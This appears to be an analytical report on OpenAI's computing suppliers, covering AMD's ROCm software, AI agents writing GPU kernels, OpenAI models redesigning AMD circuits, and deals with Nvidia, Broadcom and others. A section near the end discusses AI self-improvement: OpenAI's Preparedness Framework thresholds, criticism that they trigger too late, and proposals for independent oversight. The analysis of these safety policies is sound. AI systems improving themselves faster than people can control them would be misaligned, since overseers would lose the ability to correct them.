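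Some operations need a new algorithm to run quickly on AMD chips. If thousands of threads all add to one shared counter, the MI350X's eight arithmetic chips have to coordinate every addition, and the kernel can run more than 10 times slower than on a B200. Meta's engineers had each group of threads add up its own total first, so that only one thread per group updated the counter.

The compiler can also slow models down. *HipKittens* (2025), a paper on faster AMD kernels, found that Triton's compiler for AMD managed registers poorly and often failed to choose the fastest memory instructions. The paper also reported that in October 2025, PyTorch's built-in attention ran at 259 teraflops on an MI355X in one training test, about a tenth of the 2,500-teraflop peak that Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues list for the chip in their slides on the same project.

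Nvidia's chips can have the same problem. *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) ran identical Triton code for a physics-style calculation on several companies' GPUs. The code worked on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI325X, but the researchers estimated that it ran at no more than half its potential speed on both, probably because it relied on a style of caching that suits Intel's chips.

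The MI455X should be a better match for code written for Nvidia's GPUs. Like them, it runs threads in groups of 32, and its tile-fetching unit is almost identical to Nvidia's, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026). It also supports Nvidia's 4-bit number format. But its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, so OpenAI can't reuse the most finely tuned code it wrote for that chip. Nvidia's Rubin is very similar to Blackwell, so Nvidia's customers can keep more of their tuning when they upgrade.

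### Communication, numerical checks and serving

When Meta and AMD began working to speed up RCCL, AMD's library for communication between GPUs, it was half as fast as Nvidia's equivalent, NCCL. Part of the reason was a protocol that wrote data 128 bytes at a time, although AMD's cache stores it in 64-byte lines. Switching to 64-byte packets doubled the speed of some operations. This and other fixes brought RCCL to within 10–15% of NCCL's speed.

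Numerical checks are necessary because two correct chips can give slightly different answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 500 ones to 10,000. Adding them one at a time gives 10,000, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the ones together first gives 10,500. The number formats chips actually use are more precise, but a large model requires trillions of additions, and kernels on different chips do them in different orders. Across the tens of models that Meta trains on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, the training loss, a measure of the model's error, differed by no more than 0.3%.

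Engineers have to distinguish differences caused by rounding from errors caused by bugs or faulty hardware. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes moving 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to a chip that Meta designed. Some relied on behavior that Triton doesn't guarantee but that worked on GPUs, and one gave results outside the allowed error until the engineers made a small change. AMD's chips are much more similar to Nvidia's than Meta's chip is, but kernels can contain the same kinds of hidden assumptions. Faulty GPUs can also corrupt results without crashing. Meta compares the results of all the GPUs in a machine to find one whose results differ from the rest, and Meta's checks caught more than twice as many of these faults as AMD's tool.

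Serving software depends on less visible parts of ROCm. For example, moving idle KV caches out of GPU memory and back takes many separate copies. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which introduces SemiAnalysis's benchmark for agents, reports that ROCm had no function for grouping these copies into one operation before version 7.14. The widely used server vLLM therefore had to make them one after another. Even a company that writes its own server, as OpenAI can, needs ROCm to provide such functions.

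### What OpenAI has done on AMD chips

OpenAI's engineers started working with AMD on the MI300X. The two companies did more together on the MI355X, working on software, networking and large-scale deployment, and then moved on to Helios. By July 2026, the collaboration covered Triton, Gluon and the way LLVM generates code for AMD's chips. AMD said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was already strong at helping engineers write Triton code and was getting better at Gluon.

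According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Tillet said that when OpenAI received its Helios racks, one engineer confirmed within a few days that everything worked. This is encouraging because the MI455X's new instruction set could have caused much longer delays. But checking that the software works is much easier than making it fast, and Tillet didn't say how fast it ran.

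AMD and OpenAI said they were optimizing "GPT-class workloads" on Helios, a phrase that could cover both inference and training. Neither company has published how fast any OpenAI model runs on AMD's chips or how much of ChatGPT's traffic those chips handle. OpenAI has not announced that it has trained a frontier model on them. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, expects OpenAI to be the main user of the Helios racks in Microsoft's cloud, which would make inference at scale likely.

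### Kernels written by AI

In August 2025, AMD's researchers published GEAK, an AI agent that writes GPU kernels. Tested against 30 kernels written by experts, it got 19 right, and those ran on average at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions. An engineer could use such a tool for first drafts but would have to fix or replace about a third of them.

A year later, Meta was using agents on kernels for models in production. The agents measure a kernel, match its bottleneck to a library of known fixes, rewrite the code, and check the results and speed. In one case, an attention kernel ran at half the B200's speed because many threads were adding to the same numbers. The agent gave each group of threads its own running total, which cut the time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and made the kernel 15–20% faster than on the B200. Zhang and colleagues report that the success rate was above 80%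 across dozens of Triton kernels and that development was about ten times as fast. But human experts had worked out the fixes the agents apply.

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had gotten one Anthropic model working on AMD's MI355X GPUs in about three days, a job it estimated would once have taken 6 to 12 months. Claude ported or wrote almost all of the kernels. Anthropic buys chips, so it has less reason than AMD to overstate the quality of AMD's software, but it was about to sell shares and had a reason to overstate Claude's abilities. The result covers only prompt processing, at what Anthropic called a useful level of performance. Anthropic didn't publish a speed comparison with Nvidia or say whether it had also tested text generation.

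AMD now promotes this kind of help to buyers. Its ROCm 10 software, released in August 2026, includes agents that look for bottlenecks and rewrite kernels. AMD puts the average improvement over ROCm 7 at 3.3 times for inference and 2.4 times for training on the same hardware, according to IT-Online's *AMD ROCm 10 adds AI-native developer experience* (2026). If those figures are right, customers running AMD's test workloads on ROCm 7 were getting less than a third of the inference speed their chips could deliver.

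These agents need GPUs to test their code, and AMD doesn't have enough for its own developers. One engineer may run dozens of agents at once, and Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia gives its developers. AMD also missed its July target for nightly tests of popular open-source servers on the MI455X. OpenAI can test on its own racks, so the shortage affects OpenAI mainly through bugs and missing features in ROCm.

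### Does CUDA still tie OpenAI to Nvidia?

The best evidence that AMD's software slows its chips comes from SemiAnalysis's benchmark. Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 of their firm's own coding sessions with Claude and replayed them on open-weight models running on Nvidia and AMD hardware. When they ran Qwen3.5 on the open-source server SGLang, Nvidia's hardware performed more than 20 times better than AMD's at 90 tokens a second for each user. With GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token. Neither a share warrant nor even free chips would have made AMD cheaper in that test, because customers would still have had to pay for the building and electricity.

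But the same benchmark shows that the hardware was not the main problem. When AMD's chips ran GLM 5.3 on AMD's own serving software, ATOM, they beat Nvidia's GB300 racks on performance per dollar over part of the range. Most AI companies don't want to use ATOM because it lacks features they need. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls the fivefold gap "a snapshot, not a verdict". Nvidia's older Hopper chips ran another model, Kimi K3, poorly because nobody had written suitable kernels for them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

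Huang has argued that Nvidia will stay ahead because it also uses AI to write kernels and "nobody knows our architecture better than we do". This is a good argument that Nvidia's software will stay faster, since if AI helps both companies equally, AMD's software will improve but may never catch up. It is a weaker argument that customers are locked in, because they can accept somewhat slower software if AMD's chips are cheap enough or Nvidia has none to sell. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-center GPU business, says that customers almost never ask him about CUDA any more. But he has an interest in saying so, and AMD's customers have already chosen its chips despite CUDA.

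For a company as large as OpenAI, the cost of moving the code was probably never the main obstacle. Assigning 50 engineers to the job for a year at $1 million each would cost $50 million, at most 0.5% of the $10 billion to $16.7 billion estimated earlier for a gigawatt of AMD's chips. If the software ran 10% slower than it could, OpenAI would waste at least $1 billion of hardware. A startup renting a few hundred GPUs can't spread the cost of 50 engineers over that much hardware, so it depends on whatever the open-source servers support, and CUDA still gives Nvidia a large advantage there.

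OpenAI is unusually well placed to leave CUDA because it has its own kernel language, compiler engineers, coding models and direct access to AMD's staff. It can reasonably do so for any model that it serves on a large scale, because even small speedups justify a lot of engineering work. It is less likely to make the effort for a model that few people use or that it plans to replace within months.

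### Training is harder to move

In inference, engineers can tune the software for one finished model. Training involves many more experiments, most of which don't run long enough to justify special tuning, so the software has to be fast without it. Training also needs extra kernels to calculate how each parameter should change. Meta began using AMD's GPUs for inference in 2024 and has deployed hundreds of thousands of them. But Zhang and colleagues' paper, from October 2026, is the first account by such a large company of training on them in production.

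Meta compared ten recommendation models on equal numbers of MI350X and B200 GPUs. The AMD chips were 1% faster on average, ranging from 18% slower to 30% faster. However, Meta ran its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, while its MI350Xs used up to 1,000.

Large language models may not do as well, because they spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and the MI350X took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the B200 to do this in Meta's workloads. Some of the gap came from an older number format that the MI350X has to emulate and that newer models use less. In a separate test, the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated for a small language model were 30% slower on AMD. The recommendation models also ran on only 8 to 128 GPUs each. Zhang and colleagues mention training language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but give no speeds, and frontier training runs use far more chips.

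OpenAI could still use AMD's chips for part of its training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so OpenAI could do it on AMD racks and update the model on Nvidia's. It would have to watch the rounding differences between the chips closely, because the training calculation assumes both sets are running the same model, and small mismatches can make learning unstable.

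## OpenAI's models in AMD's chip design

OpenAI's engineers tune software for chips that AMD already makes. OpenAI's models have also begun to rewrite the circuits of chips that AMD has yet to release. On 18 November 2026, in a post titled *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI reported improvements of up to 14% in AMD's flagship GPU design and smaller ones in its next flagship CPU. AMD's Lisa Su called the results "fantastic", according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?*

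### RTL and PPA

Chip designers first describe a circuit in code. At the register-transfer level (RTL), the code specifies which values the chip stores at each tick of its clock and what it calculates from them before the next tick. AMD writes its RTL in a language called SystemVerilog. Synthesis software turns the code into logic gates, and other tools place the gates on the chip and connect them (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). After final checks, the company sends the design to be manufactured, a step called tape-out.

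Two pieces of RTL can do the same job with different amounts of hardware. Suppose a circuit has to output either a × b or a × c, depending on a signal s:

`y = s ? (a * b) : (a * c);`

`y = a * (s ? b : c);`

Read literally, the top line needs two multipliers and discards one of the results. The bottom line chooses between b and c before multiplying, so it needs only one multiplier. Good synthesis software would probably make this change by itself, so a model has to find savings that the software misses.

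Engineers judge a chip design by its power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity it uses, how fast it runs and how much silicon it takes up. Improving one of these often makes another worse. For example, dividing a calculation into more steps lets the clock run faster but requires extra registers to hold the intermediate results.

### How a model improves a circuit

OpenAI's model starts with a working block of the chip, which might do arithmetic, control other circuits or move data, and rewrites its SystemVerilog code. It then uses tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to check that the new block behaves like the old one and to compare the two blocks' power, performance and area. OpenAI hasn't said which model it used for AMD or published any of the rewritten code.

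Researchers in Belgium have published a very similar process in full. In *ARES*, Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose one edit at a time to a circuit. Their software ran the old and new circuits on 10,000 random inputs, and a formal checker then had to prove them equivalent. If the edit passed, commercial Synopsys tools measured the new circuit. The software kept the edit only if it improved a combined PPA score, and the next edit started from the best version so far.

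The proof is necessary because random tests cover so few of the possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

With GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, this process improved the combined score of three unoptimized designs by 18–34%. It also achieved a 36% improvement on an arithmetic unit that experts had already optimized by hand. These findings make OpenAI's results for AMD easier to believe, although a university's arithmetic unit probably has more room for improvement than a flagship GPU.

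### Results on real chips

OpenAI began using its models this way in early 2025, when it used o3-mini to help design its own chip, Jalapeño. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. At that stage the models mostly saved time. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in 2025 that human experts could have found the same improvements with about another month of work, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*.

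| Design | Gain that OpenAI reports | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less area | Changes confirmed in finished chips |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less area | Changes confirmed in finished chips |
| AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA | Some changes in a design sent for manufacture |
| AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit PPA gains in key blocks | Gains verified by AMD |

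AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is the best evidence for the GPU result. A mistake in a taped-out chip is expensive, so AMD presumably checked the new circuits carefully. It has also added other changes to its production design files for future chips.

OpenAI describes the GPU work as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, but doesn't explain how it measured a year. A 14% gain is tiny compared with the jump from AMD's MI355X to the MI455X, which does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast. The "year" therefore probably refers to how much AMD's engineers would normally improve existing circuits, without the new manufacturing processes, memory and layouts that account for much of the progress between generations.

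### What 14% could mean

OpenAI hasn't split the 14% into power, performance and area, or given the formula that combines them. Researchers use several. Cuyckens and colleagues multiply three ratios, so that a lower score is better:

score = (new area ÷ old area) × (new power ÷ old power) × (new delay ÷ old delay)

*GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for chip-design models, instead turns each ratio upside down and takes the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that a higher score is better. *CktEvo* (2026), another benchmark, concentrates on area and delay. The choice matters a lot:

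| Meaning of "14% better" | If all three improve equally | If only area improves |
|---|---|---|
| The product falls by 14% | Each falls by 4.9% | Area falls by 14% |
| The geometric mean rises by 14% | Each falls by 12.3% | Area falls by 32.5% |

The "up to 14%" figure is the best result, and OpenAI hasn't published an average. OpenAI applies the figure to AMD's "GPU IP", an industry term for reusable circuit designs, so it may describe one block rather than a whole GPU. If, for example, the rewritten blocks use 30% of a rack's power and the changes cut their power by 14%, the rack would use 4.2% less. Across a gigawatt, that would save 42 megawatts, enough for about 170 more Helios racks at an estimated 245 kilowatts each. This would be useful, but it wouldn't decide whether OpenAI buys from AMD or Nvidia. Smaller arithmetic circuits also wouldn't directly speed up text generation when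 memory bandwidth is the limit.

OpenAI hasn't named the AMD product or published measurements from finished chips that contain the changes. Finished chips can still need a lot of work. A revised version of Jalapeño reportedly delivered up to 25% more performance per watt than the original, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*.

### The test on two small processors

OpenAI compared five of its successive models on two open-source processor cores. PicoRV32 is a compact core for reprogrammable chips, and Ibex is the embedded processor in the OpenTitan security chip. Each model had to make a core execute more instructions per second, either by editing the existing RTL or by designing a new core from written requirements.

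A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original core's area. For every other design, OpenAI measured the average instructions per clock cycle on programs the model hadn't seen, then multiplied this by the highest clock speed that Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, estimated for the design. A change that raised instructions per cycle by 20% but lowered the clock speed by 25% would make the core 10% slower (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). The fastest design OpenAI saw for each core scored 1.0.

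At roughly 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on average for both PicoRV32 and Ibex, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra when editing PicoRV32. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across both tasks, both cores and several token budgets, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to luck.

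These averages are hard to interpret because they include failed runs. A model that scores 0.9 in half its runs and fails the rest gets the same average as one that always scores 0.45. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore have doubled its predecessor's score by producing faster cores, by making fewer mistakes, or both. The scores also don't show how much faster the new cores were than the originals.

With the same token budget, every model did better building a new core from the requirements than editing the old one. Starting over lets a model abandon a structure chosen for other reasons, such as keeping PicoRV32 small. But OpenAI points out that starting over also lets a model leave out features, such as performance counters and additional instructions, that barely affect speed on the test programs. A company selling the processor might need those features and would be unlikely to accept a core 16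 times as large.

The estimated clock speeds are another weakness. Cuyckens and colleagues warn that with a weak synthesis tool, a model can get credit for changes that a commercial tool would have made anyway. They use Synopsys tools to avoid this. OpenAI also used Synopsys tools in its work for AMD, but it used Yosys for the small cores. It also estimated speeds before physical layout, when wire delays are still uncertain.

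Short tests can miss problems too. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, had AI agents develop a similar small processor and ran promising versions on a reprogrammable chip. One version used fewer clock cycles than its predecessor over 10 repetitions of a benchmark but 9.98% more over 8,000. After 237 repetitions, a circuit that predicts when to delay memory reads had got stuck in a bad state. OpenAI hasn't said how long its test programs ran. AMD's chips should be less prone to this kind of fault because the model had to preserve each block's behavior, whereas in the small-core test it could change how the processor worked.

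### A better supplier and a closer tie

OpenAI was advising AMD on hardware before its models wrote any of AMD's circuits. Su has said that the companies' joint work on Microsoft's cloud led to OpenAI becoming a design partner for the MI450, according to CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*. By July 2026, AMD (2026) was calling the relationship "full-stack co-design". A design partner usually tells a chipmaker what its software needs, but OpenAI's models now also do part of AMD's engineering.

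The new circuits will probably come too late for OpenAI's first gigawatt. AMD was already shipping the MI455X when OpenAI announced that some of the changes were in a recently taped-out design. OpenAI refers to AMD's "next generation flagship GPU", which may mean the MI500, though neither company has confirmed it. If it does mean the MI500, the changes could make the five optional gigawatts more attractive.

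OpenAI also benefits if AMD's chips sell well to others. If it earned all of its warrant shares, it would own about 8.9% of AMD and gain about 9 cents for every dollar the work added to AMD's value. But AMD also sells GPUs to Anthropic and Meta. Unless a private agreement prevents it, these competitors will get the improved circuits too, and OpenAI will have helped make their computing cheaper.

AMD also takes a risk, because it is opening some of its most valuable designs to a company that makes its own AI chip. The companies haven't said who owns the circuits that OpenAI's models design, or whether OpenAI may train models on AMD's code.

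If the gains hold up in finished chips, AMD will be a stronger competitor to Nvidia, and OpenAI will have more bargaining power with both. But the work also gives OpenAI a reason to stay with AMD, because some of what its models and engineers are learning about AMD's designs would be useless with another supplier. AMD is less tied to OpenAI, because it also works with Synopsys and Microsoft on AI tools for chip design. In early evaluations, one of these tools cut the time to find and fix design errors by 25–40%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys advances agentic AI chip design with AMD and Microsoft*.

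AMD may not keep its early advantage for long. On 30 September, Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that they will train to use Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would. They plan to sell it worldwide and share the revenue, but have not given a price or release date. They will not train the model on customers' data, according to Investing News Network's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*. Nothing in the announcement would prevent Nvidia from becoming a customer. If Nvidia's chips improved as much as AMD's, OpenAI would get better hardware from both but would depend on Nvidia as much as before.

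### AI self-improvement

Better chips give OpenAI more computing power, which it can use to train better models, and those models may then design better chips. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, has a category for models that speed up AI research, including work on their own capabilities. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks could appear faster than people can identify and control them.

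OpenAI sets two thresholds in this category. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generation of model improvement taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

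Chip design has so far been a slow and minor route to self-improvement. Jalapeño took nine months from its first RTL to tape-out, and a company still has to manufacture and install its chips after that. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 14% in about six weeks. Even if AMD's whole GPU became 14% better, OpenAI would gain little compared with what it adds by renting more chips.

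The results matter more as evidence of what the models can do. A model that can improve expert-written circuits can probably also improve the code that trains AI models, and OpenAI could use better training code within days. A year of progress in under five months is more than 2.4 times the normal pace. This figure describes circuits rather than AI models, so it can't be compared directly with the fivefold threshold, but it shows that some expert engineering is already much faster.

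The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold would trigger too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could progress at five times the 2024 pace for half a year, making two and a half years' worth of progress before it had to stop (the essay rounds this to about three). Anthropic used a twofold threshold. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of improvement or a superhuman research scientist, and that it can relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a competitor releases a similar model without them. In OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators.

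The complaint about measurement is convincing, and it also applies to the AMD work. OpenAI can't show that it achieved a year of chip progress without defining what a year of progress is, and agreeing on what counts as a generation of AI models will be much harder. For AMD's chips, at least, another company checked some of the results and had to decide whether to manufacture the chips.

The threshold may be less permissive in practice than the essay suggests. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, it treated that as significant without waiting for proof that the model had them. If it applied the same standard to self-improvement, it might act well before six months of fivefold progress. But OpenAI would still be judging its own models, and it would have a strong commercial reason to continue.

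The essay proposes that an independent body should make the judgment, using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI would have to halt when the time horizon passed two months, roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. Outsiders could check this more easily than OpenAI's current threshold. But the time horizon doesn't measure how much research has sped up, and OpenAI could speed it up a great deal by running thousands of models on shorter tasks.

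## OpenAI's other suppliers, Nvidia included

AMD's 6 gigawatts are about a fifth of the computing capacity that OpenAI has announced or appears to have arranged. Nvidia still has the largest share, and Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI make its own chip, comes second. OpenAI also has arrangements with Cerebras and Amazon and reportedly plans to buy chips from Google.

### How Nvidia's $100 billion became $30 billion

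In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in ten instalments, as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* reports that the companies never turned the letter into a contract. By January 2026 the plan was effectively on hold because investors had become more cautious about AI. In February, Nvidia was close to replacing it with a direct investment of up to $30 billion, part of a funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) described the stake as settled by June and listed OpenAI among the early customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

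The new investment is smaller, but its reported terms don't make the money depend on OpenAI expanding its computing capacity. The original instalments did depend on this, so OpenAI would have had to keep installing Nvidia's systems to receive them. In a round due to raise more than $100 billion, Nvidia's $30 billion would buy at most 3.6% of OpenAI. By comparison, OpenAI would own about 8.9% of AMD if it earned all of its warrant shares.

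OpenAI did not cut its orders when Nvidia reduced its investment. In August 2026, Huang announced 12 gigawatts by 2030, more than the amount in the letter of intent.

### The Ohio campus

Much of that capacity will probably go into one campus in Pike County, Ohio. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg report, OpenAI has agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment.

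This is the first campus OpenAI has leased directly rather than through a cloud company. It makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft and Oracle but more dependent on Nvidia. If Nvidia's exclusivity lasts as long as the lease, OpenAI will have to use only Nvidia's chips there until the late 2040s, through several generations of hardware. At full size, the campus would have more capacity than the entire AMD agreement covers.

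Nvidia won this position partly by guaranteeing some of OpenAI's obligations. The buildings' financiers have to trust that OpenAI can pay rent for 20 years, so Nvidia has promised to cover defined parts of the rent and power payments, and of the buildings' value, if OpenAI defaults. The guarantees cover nine buildings and 4.25 gigawatts, and are capped at $105 billion. Nvidia can later extend its support to the full 8 gigawatts.

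*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) uses the companies' filings to trace how these guarantees work. Each one takes effect only when its building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to do so after 31 January 2028. Nvidia would then pay only if OpenAI defaulted and didn't fix the default within the time allowed, and only after checking the claim. By 17 November 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees, although it had put $1.5 billion into SB Energy. OpenAI isn't paying for the campus yet either. Its payments start only when capacity is available, according to Insider.gr's Greek report on the deal, *Έως και 105 δισ. δολάρια για data center της OpenAI*.

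AMD could not easily make a similar offer. At the end of June, it could lose at most $4.1 billion on its own lease guarantees, about 4% of Nvidia's maximum in Ohio. AMD's warrant also does little to get a data center built, because OpenAI earns shares only after someone has bought the chips, while a guarantee helps raise the money beforehand.

But Nvidia now has a large financial exposure to OpenAI. The Ohio maximum is about 1.6 times Nvidia's record quarterly profit of $65.3 billion. Nvidia had earlier discussed guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, and its shares fell 5% after reports of that plan. It is also reportedly discussing separate financing for OpenAI's chip purchases, which could reach $350 billion over the life of the project.

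### Broadcom and Jalapeño

OpenAI's most ambitious alternative to Nvidia is designing its own chips. In October 2025 it announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators and networking equipment with Broadcom, a chipmaker that helps other companies turn their designs into working products. The companies planned to start deployment in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*.

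OpenAI unveiled the first of these chips, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. It is built only for inference, or running finished language models, so it can omit some of the flexibility that GPUs need for training, scientific simulations and other work. According to Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip*, its designers tried to avoid unnecessary data movement and to balance arithmetic, memory and networking.

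In June, early samples of Jalapeño were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and other models in OpenAI's laboratories at the intended speed and power. OpenAI expects the chip's performance per watt to be "substantially better than current state-of-the-art", but gave no figure with the announcement. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was more modest, calling the chip competitive with Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Google's TPUs, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026). Nvidia has since started shipping Rubin in large volumes, so matching Blackwell would leave Jalapeño a generation behind.

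OpenAI could still save money with a somewhat slower chip. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia charges roughly $4 for every $1 of direct production cost. With its own chip, OpenAI has to pay Broadcom's margin instead, plus design costs that it can spread over gigawatts of hardware. It also controls the software from the start and doesn't need CUDA. However, like Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Jalapeño carries the risk of depending on TSMC for manufacturing.

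In late October 2026, OpenAI still planned to start using the chip before the end of the year. Tan has named Microsoft as one of the partners that will host it. To install all 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, OpenAI and Broadcom would have to average more than 3 gigawatts a year. AMD, which has sold data-center GPUs for years, plans about 3 gigawatts for all its customers in 2027. A delay seems likely, even if the chip works well.

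AMD will also gain from Jalapeño, because OpenAI has chosen AMD processors as the hosts for these first custom accelerators, a role like that of the EPYC processors in a Helios rack. But host processors are worth much less than the GPUs that the accelerators could displace, and under the published terms only Instinct GPUs count toward OpenAI's warrant.

### Cerebras, Amazon and Google

Cerebras sells systems for very fast inference. OpenAI had been exploring chips from Cerebras and another startup, Groq, since 2025, and Kumar cites a Reuters report that the two would handle about 10% of OpenAI's inference. OpenAI has since committed $20 billion to Cerebras and received warrants in return, much as it did from AMD. J.P. Morgan counts 0.75 gigawatts of Cerebras capacity in the AI labs' announced deals, probably all of it for OpenAI. The amount already running is not public.

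Groq and Cerebras are no longer clear alternatives to Nvidia. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside its own. On 1 December 2026, The Capitalist's *I NEVER shared secrets* reported that Nvidia was also partnering with Cerebras to speed up AI agents. OpenAI may end up buying very fast inference from companies that work closely with Nvidia.

Amazon, like Nvidia, combines investment with supply. In February 2026 it was considering investing up to $50 billion in OpenAI, as part of a broader partnership involving the use of OpenAI's models. J.P. Morgan counts 7 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips in the labs' deals. An agreement Anthropic announced in April accounts for up to 5 of these, so the other 2 are probably OpenAI's. OpenAI has a financial reason to use Trainium if Amazon is also a large shareholder, but there is no public evidence of how much work it has moved to those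 chips.

OpenAI has used Google's TPUs for longer. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting them through Google Cloud to run ChatGPT and other products, and hoped they would lower the cost of inference. Google was not renting it the most powerful versions, according to the Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI turns to Google's AI chips to power its products, source says*. OpenAI initially denied having concrete plans to use TPUs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google*, so it probably rented few of them.

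OpenAI now intends to buy Google's TPUs outright, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026), a late-October Bloomberg report that relies on one unnamed person. Both companies declined to comment, and the final terms were not known. TechRadar's *OpenAI to purchase Google TPU chips as AI infrastructure demand surges* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects most of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2027. If OpenAI's purchase follows that timetable, the TPUs would arrive at about the same time as TensorWave's AMD racks.

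OpenAI may also be able to rent TPUs from Oracle, which already rents computing to it and announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud. But TPUs are scarce too. Demand from Anthropic and others has been so high that even Google's own research teams have had to wait for them.

### Announced, contracted and running capacity

The table shows how far each arrangement has come. A blank cell means that no figure is public.

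| Supplier to OpenAI | Announced or reported | Contracted | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 12 gigawatts by 2030 | Up to about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, from 2028 | Nearly all of the 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025 |
| Broadcom (Jalapeño) | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | | |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | First Helios racks, number unknown |
| Amazon (Trainium) | About 2 gigawatts (inferred) | | |
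| Cerebras | 0.75 gigawatts | $20 billion commitment | |
| Google (TPU) | | | Some rented in 2025, amount unknown |

The announced and reported amounts add up to about 31 gigawatts, of which Nvidia has 39%, Broadcom 33% and AMD 20%. In June, The Tech Portal estimated the total at about 26 gigawatts, which matches the original Nvidia plan plus the Broadcom and AMD agreements.

If OpenAI built everything in the table, most of its new capacity would use chips from suppliers other than Nvidia. But the plans for those chips are less certain. If OpenAI bought only the binding gigawatt from AMD and deployed only 3 gigawatts of Jalapeño, while the other arrangements went ahead as planned, Nvidia would supply 64% of the new capacity. In either case, OpenAI would be using several times as much Nvidia hardware in 2030 as at the end of 2025.

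### J.P. Morgan's count of the labs' deals

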